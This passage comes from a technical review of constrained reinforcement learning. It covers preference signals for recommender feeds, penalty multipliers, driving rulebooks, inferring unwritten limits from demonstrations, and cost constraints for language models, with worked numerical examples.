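The argument for putting stated preferences first is that people sometimes act against them. People stop to look at a car crash without wanting to see more crashes, and an algorithm that treats every pause as a request will show them more. The Twitter audit supports this for political posts, which people wanted less when the algorithm had chosen them. Ranking by stated preference also lets users correct the agent when they dislike their own habits, which they couldn't do if it learned only from those habits.

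Those who favour behavioural data reply that people can give survey answers without acting on them. Someone can ask for more science programmes and skip every one, and a feed built from such answers may match what they wish they watched better than what they want when they open the app. Behavioural data also covers every user and every video, while surveys reach few of either. Ranking by stated preferences can also narrow what users see. In the audit, it removed political opponents from the feed more than it removed hostility.

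A return to the app can be interpreted as a sign of satisfaction or of compulsive use. Researchers often treat it as satisfaction, since a person who comes back the next day has had time to think. *SaFRO* counts it that way, and Milli and colleagues mention a method that infers people's considered preferences from when they return. The Commission, however, lists frequent opening of the app among the signs of compulsive use. A constraint that required a minimum number of return visits would therefore push an agent towards what the regulator wants it to avoid. To distinguish satisfaction from compulsion, a platform would have to ask people whether they are glad they came back.

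Some behaviour is a considered choice. If someone sets a daily limit in the morning and keeps to it at night, the platform has good evidence of what they want. A user who overrides the limit every night has expressed two preferences, and the platform has to decide which to follow. The Commission's complaint that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss implies that the limit set in the morning should carry more weight.

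The evidence so far doesn't justify ranking entirely by stated preference. The audit tested this on 20 tweets per person, without showing anyone the resulting feed in normal use. The evidence better supports a narrower use of surveys, in which the agent keeps learning from behaviour but a minimum level of stated approval limits what it may recommend. To avoid the failure in the audit, the platform would have to apply that minimum separately to political posts and other sensitive subjects, and check it with surveys the agent never trains on.

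## Choosing the limit when it is wrong, in conflict or unwritten

Most methods for enforcing a constraint start from a written limit. But an engineer may have a limit that no policy can meet, two limits that conflict, or only examples of how skilled operators act when they have never stated their rules. Researchers have studied these situations mostly in simulation, where they know the true constraint and can measure how far a method misses it.

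### A test suite with adjustable limits

In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World Reinforcement Learning Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with difficulties common in real systems, such as delays, faulty sensors and safety constraints.

| Simulated body | Some of its limits |
|---|---|
| Cart that swings up a pole and balances it | Position on the track, acceleration, speed of the pole's rotation when it is nearly upright |
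| Two-legged walker | Joint angles, joint speeds, an upright torso |
| Four-legged robot | Joint angles, joint speeds, force on the feet |
| Humanoid | Joint angles, joint speeds, force on the feet, head and torso |

Lowering a setting called the safety coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, tightens the limits. The researchers first used two of the leading learning algorithms of the time to train agents that ignored the limits, and counted more violations as they lowered the coefficient. The violations were also spread unevenly over each run; the cart, for example, broke its limits more often while it was swinging back and forth.

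In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the agents for keeping to the limits:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the number of limits the agent satisfies at that step, and $\alpha$ is the weight on safety. Raising $\alpha$ soon reduced violations, but setting it too high quickly ruined task performance.

For example, suppose balancing the cart's pole earns 0.9 per step but breaks one of the three limits, and standing still earns nothing but satisfies all three. Balancing then scores $0.9(1-\alpha) + 2\alpha$ and standing still scores $3\alpha$, so standing still scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.47. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues called this weighted sum a naive way to handle safety and used it to illustrate the conflict between goals.

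Early failures in training can also make an agent too cautious. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small island without stepping into the water. After early failures, the agent moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point, so it stayed dry but rarely reached the goal. When the researchers gave it the distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it explored more of the island and learned the best route.

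Real agents seldom have such a measurement, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps the agent is from danger. On simulated driving, navigation and hand-control tasks, agents with this prediction learned faster and had fewer violations during training. But the network learns from the agent's own failures, so some have to happen first.

### When no policy can meet the threshold

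*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) used the same suite to study thresholds that are wrong. Its example is a product manager who wants to improve one measurement without letting another fall by more than "approximately X%". X is often inaccurate, and there may be no way to improve the first measurement without a larger fall in the second. If the company has no simulator or other way to test the threshold beforehand, it discovers either problem only after deployment.

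An ordinary Lagrange multiplier works badly when no policy can meet the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.115 but no policy can bring the cost below 0.2. With a step size of 1, the multiplier, which is the weight on violations, grows by at least 0.085 in every round and reaches at least 850 after 10,000 rounds. By then the reward has little influence, and the agent sacrifices the task to reduce a cost that it can never bring down to the threshold.

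Their method, MetaL, keeps the multiplier but also learns how fast to change it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\, e^{\eta}\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

After each update, the method uses data held back from that update to test how accurately the agent's value model predicts future reward minus the penalty for violations. It then adjusts $\eta$ to reduce the error. In the cart task with an attainable threshold, the step size grew while there were many violations and shrank once the cart met the threshold. With an unattainable threshold, $\eta$ fell until the step size was close to zero. The penalty then stayed nearly fixed, and the agent maximised its reward with that penalty in place.

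Calian and colleagues tested all four bodies with four settings of the safety coefficient and several thresholds. The highest possible reward was 1,000. Overshoot is how far average violations exceed the threshold. The combined score is the reward minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

| Method | Reward | Overshoot | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
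| Ordinary multiplier | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed penalty of 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |

MetaL halved the overshoot and reduced the reward by less than 1%. Where the limits were loose enough to meet, it did about as well as the ordinary multiplier. A fixed penalty of 0.1 did nearly as well overall but failed completely on the humanoid with the loosest limits. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the reward by more than half without reducing violations.

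The ordinary multiplier still had less overshoot than MetaL, and it would have the higher combined score if each unit of overshoot subtracted about 3,900 points instead of 1,000. Calian and colleagues intend their method for violations that are undesirable "yet they are not catastrophic", such as using too much energy. If the method were used to limit the force a robot may exert on a person, it could let the robot exceed a limit that was meant to be absolute in exchange for more reward.

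MetaL isn't told which kind of limit it is enforcing. It chooses the step size to make the value model more accurate, so the final multiplier doesn't reflect anyone's judgement of how bad a violation is. A multiplier that keeps growing is a warning that the threshold is impossible to meet. MetaL removes that warning, so engineers have to watch how far the agent exceeds the threshold instead.

However, violations don't prove that a threshold is wrong. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng attributes many of them to how agents learn. At each update, the agent seeks the highest reward that appears to satisfy the constraint, but it estimates this from limited data, so it often violates the limit. Feng's method gives the constraint more weight when a violation is likely. It reduced violations by up to 99% compared with other leading methods,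 with similar task performance. An engineer should therefore rule out this cause before relaxing a threshold.

Sometimes the threshold itself is uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) assumes that the agent can observe the threshold only with random error, and analyses both optimistic and pessimistic estimates of it. A pessimistic estimate adds a safety margin that can shrink as more observations arrive.

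### Ranking, slack or stopping

Limits that are each reasonable can together rule out every action, as the first list of limits for the chiller plants sometimes did. A designer can then rank the limits, make the system stop, or allow measured slack, as the spacecraft's filter did for every limit except separation.

Suppose a parked lorry partly blocks a delivery van's lane. The van should keep 1 m away from parked vehicles, stay on its side of a solid line and not hold up traffic. If it stays in its lane, it will pass only 0.6 m from the lorry. The last column adds the squares of the violations, counting ten minutes of holding up traffic as 1 m.

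| Action | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Traffic held up | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 0.4 m | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cross the line slightly | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0 | 0.08 |
| Cross the line further | 0 | 0.4 m | 0 | 0.16 |
| Stop until the lorry leaves | 0 | 0 | 10 min | 1.00 |

A ranking that puts clearance first, traffic second and the line last makes the van cross the line by 0.4 m. A ranking that put the line first, traffic second and clearance last would keep the van in its lane. Measured slack makes it cross by 0.2 m, because squaring makes one large violation count for more than two small ones. If the designer added the violations without squaring them, the first three actions would tie. A rule to stop whenever no action meets every limit leaves the van waiting behind the lorry.

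*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the ranking system behind the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that is zero when the car complies and grows with the violation. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility", because a moving car has to do something even when every option is bad.

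For this to work, the rules have to distinguish small violations from large ones. If a rule records only whether the car exceeded 45 km/h, a car that has to exceed the limit scores the same at 50 as at 90. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess. Four seconds above the limit with a top speed of 50 km/h would score 20, and three seconds with a top speed of 60 would score 45. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to the body. This energy depends on the square of the speed, so halving the speed before an unavoidable impact removes about three quarters of it.

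In one of their examples, a car can't stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. If an oncoming vehicle is in the other lane, both options end in a collision. The researchers put avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

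The drawback of a strict ranking is that no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. In the van example, the van would cross the line by another metre to gain the last centimetre of clearance. Similarly, under the ranking by fault, the car would choose a severe crash caused by someone else over a light one that was its own fault.

Designers can avoid this by giving some rules equal rank. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), ordinary weighting corresponds to giving all rules equal rank, while a complete ranking gives each rule its own place. A rulebook can combine the two, and it can leave some pairs unranked, such as damage to property and harm to animals. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), lane keeping and the speed limit have equal rank. The car compares paths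 by the larger of the two violations on each, so it prefers a path where that violation is 0.1 to one where it is 0.4.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) combines ranking with slack in a driving controller and lists the thresholds of all 25 rules it uses for evaluation, including limits of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Some of the rules are only proxies. One requires the car to stay within 2.4 m of the path a recorded driver took, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the evaluation never counts as broken.

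No single ranking of rules suits every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, points out that an ambulance on duty may have to drive against the traffic, which puts progress above the rules of the road. It also offers a way to learn a ranking from people's choices between pairs of recorded paths. An algorithm swaps the priorities of groups of rules as long as this improves agreement with those choices. The result depends on who chose. Censi and colleagues would prefer national regulations to set the priorities after public debate.

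### Inferring a limit from what operators avoid

Experienced operators often follow rules that nobody has written down. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such rules by comparing what people do with what they would be expected to do without them. They assume that people usually choose well but not perfectly, so that the probability of a route rises with its reward $R$:

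$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{route})}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{permitted routes}} e^{R}$$

A constraint removes routes from the sum $Z$, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The method looks for the constraint that makes the observed behaviour most likely without ruling out anything people did.

Suppose ten people cross a park that has four possible routes, with a lower reward for a longer walk.

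| Route | Reward | Expected share without a rule | People who took it | Effect of forbidding it on the likelihood of the ten walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | −1 | 66% | 0 | 52,000 times higher |
| Along the path | −2 | 24% | 8 | Falls to zero |
| Round the pond | −3 | 9% | 2 | Falls to zero |
| Round the whole park | −6 | 0.4% | 0 | 1.05 times higher |

None of the ten people took the first route, across the lawn, or the last. Without a rule, about two thirds of them should have crossed the lawn, so something is probably keeping them off it. The last route is so long that all ten would most likely avoid it even if it were allowed, so their behaviour can't show whether it is forbidden.

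If the method could forbid any combination of actions, it would forbid everything people didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little.

They first tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, with 100 journeys from one bottom corner to the other. It found constraints on squares, moves and types of terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so the journeys were unlikely to include it even without a ban. Missing the ban does no harm while the goal stays the same, but an agent with a goal in the opposite direction would need to know about it.

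In the second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had estimated the volunteers' normal preferences from walks without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It didn't mark all of the obstacle's squares, but it marked enough to make crossing it unlikely. It also wrongly marked three free squares. A lower stopping threshold could have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of adding more false constraints.

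The method requires demonstrations without a single violation. If one of the ten people had crossed the lawn, the method could no longer infer a ban, even if the other nine had taken a longer route to avoid it. Real operators make exceptions, and the old controller of the chiller plants sometimes broke the limits that its engineers had listed. The inference also depends on the assumed reward. If people avoid the lawn because they enjoy the view from the path, and the assumed reward leaves that out, the method will infer a rule that doesn't exist.

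### Why logs contain few violations

An agent could learn a limit more directly from examples on both sides of it, but violations are rare because operators try to avoid them. If one run in 1,000 breaks a limit, a log of 3,000 runs contains three violations on average. A model that labels every run safe would be 99.9% accurate on such data but would miss every violation. If nobody has stated the limit, even those three violations may be unlabeled.

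Careful operators also keep a margin. If the cold aisle of a data centre has always stayed between 20 and 24°C, the records fit a limit of 25°C and one of 30°C equally well.

A log without violations doesn't show that violations are impossible. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 runs, this is

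$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If 3,000 independent trials produce no violation, we can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper bound after $n$ trials without a violation is about $3/n$, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the agent will work. Three thousand consecutive minutes of cooling in one mild week are much closer to a single trial than to 3,000, and they provide no evidence about a heatwave.

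### Learning constraints from simulated violations and written rules

One way to get examples of violations without causing any is to simulate them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from safe demonstrations by an expert and proceed in four steps:

1. They train a model to predict how the system responds to each action.
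2. They change the expert's actions slightly and use the model to simulate the results.
3. They keep the changed sequences that would have earned more than the expert did, including an estimate of later reward.
4. They train a network to classify these sequences as unsafe and the expert's own actions as safe.

If the expert made the best permitted choice, any choice with a higher reward must break a constraint. The researchers prove this for a perfect expert and exact predictions. In practice the expert is imperfect and the predictions are approximate, so the method may classify a better route as forbidden just because the expert overlooked it.

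In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the method learned matched the true ones with an average score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method averaged 0.43, even though it also had data that could include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the learned constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than agents trained with the earlier method. In one task with a four-legged robot, unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 88 to 3, and the reward fell by 10%.

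When the researchers knew the form of the constraint but not its threshold, a simpler version of the method could estimate the threshold from a single demonstration. For a robot that had to stay above −3 on a line, it estimated a limit of −2.98. For another robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which is safe but would needlessly keep the robot almost one unit away from the boundary. The earlier method estimated −3.99 for that robot, which is dangerous because it would let the robot go almost one unit past the boundary.

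*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes an agent that uses demonstrations to estimate how safe each state is and learns to return to safer states when it is in unfamiliar ones. This may be enough for the agent to act safely, but the method doesn't recover the constraint, so the operator has no written limit to inspect, dispute or change.

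Researchers also apply constraints to language models, where the action is the next piece of text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) learns the constraints from data, because they are hard to write by hand when the same sentence can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a framework that translates a written rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", into a cost function.

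An engineer translating the rule into a cost function has to settle questions that the rule leaves open, such as which phone numbers are private. A shop's number is public and a customer's usually isn't, although the two look the same. The engineer also has to choose a threshold for the total cost. If each disclosure costs 1 and the threshold is an average of 0.01 per conversation, the agent may reveal someone's data in one conversation out of 100. The written rule allows no disclosures, so its threshold has to be zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a constraint as hard if its threshold equals the lowest possible cost, and soft if the threshold is higher. Even with a threshold of zero, the agent can reveal any private data that the learned cost function fails to recognise.
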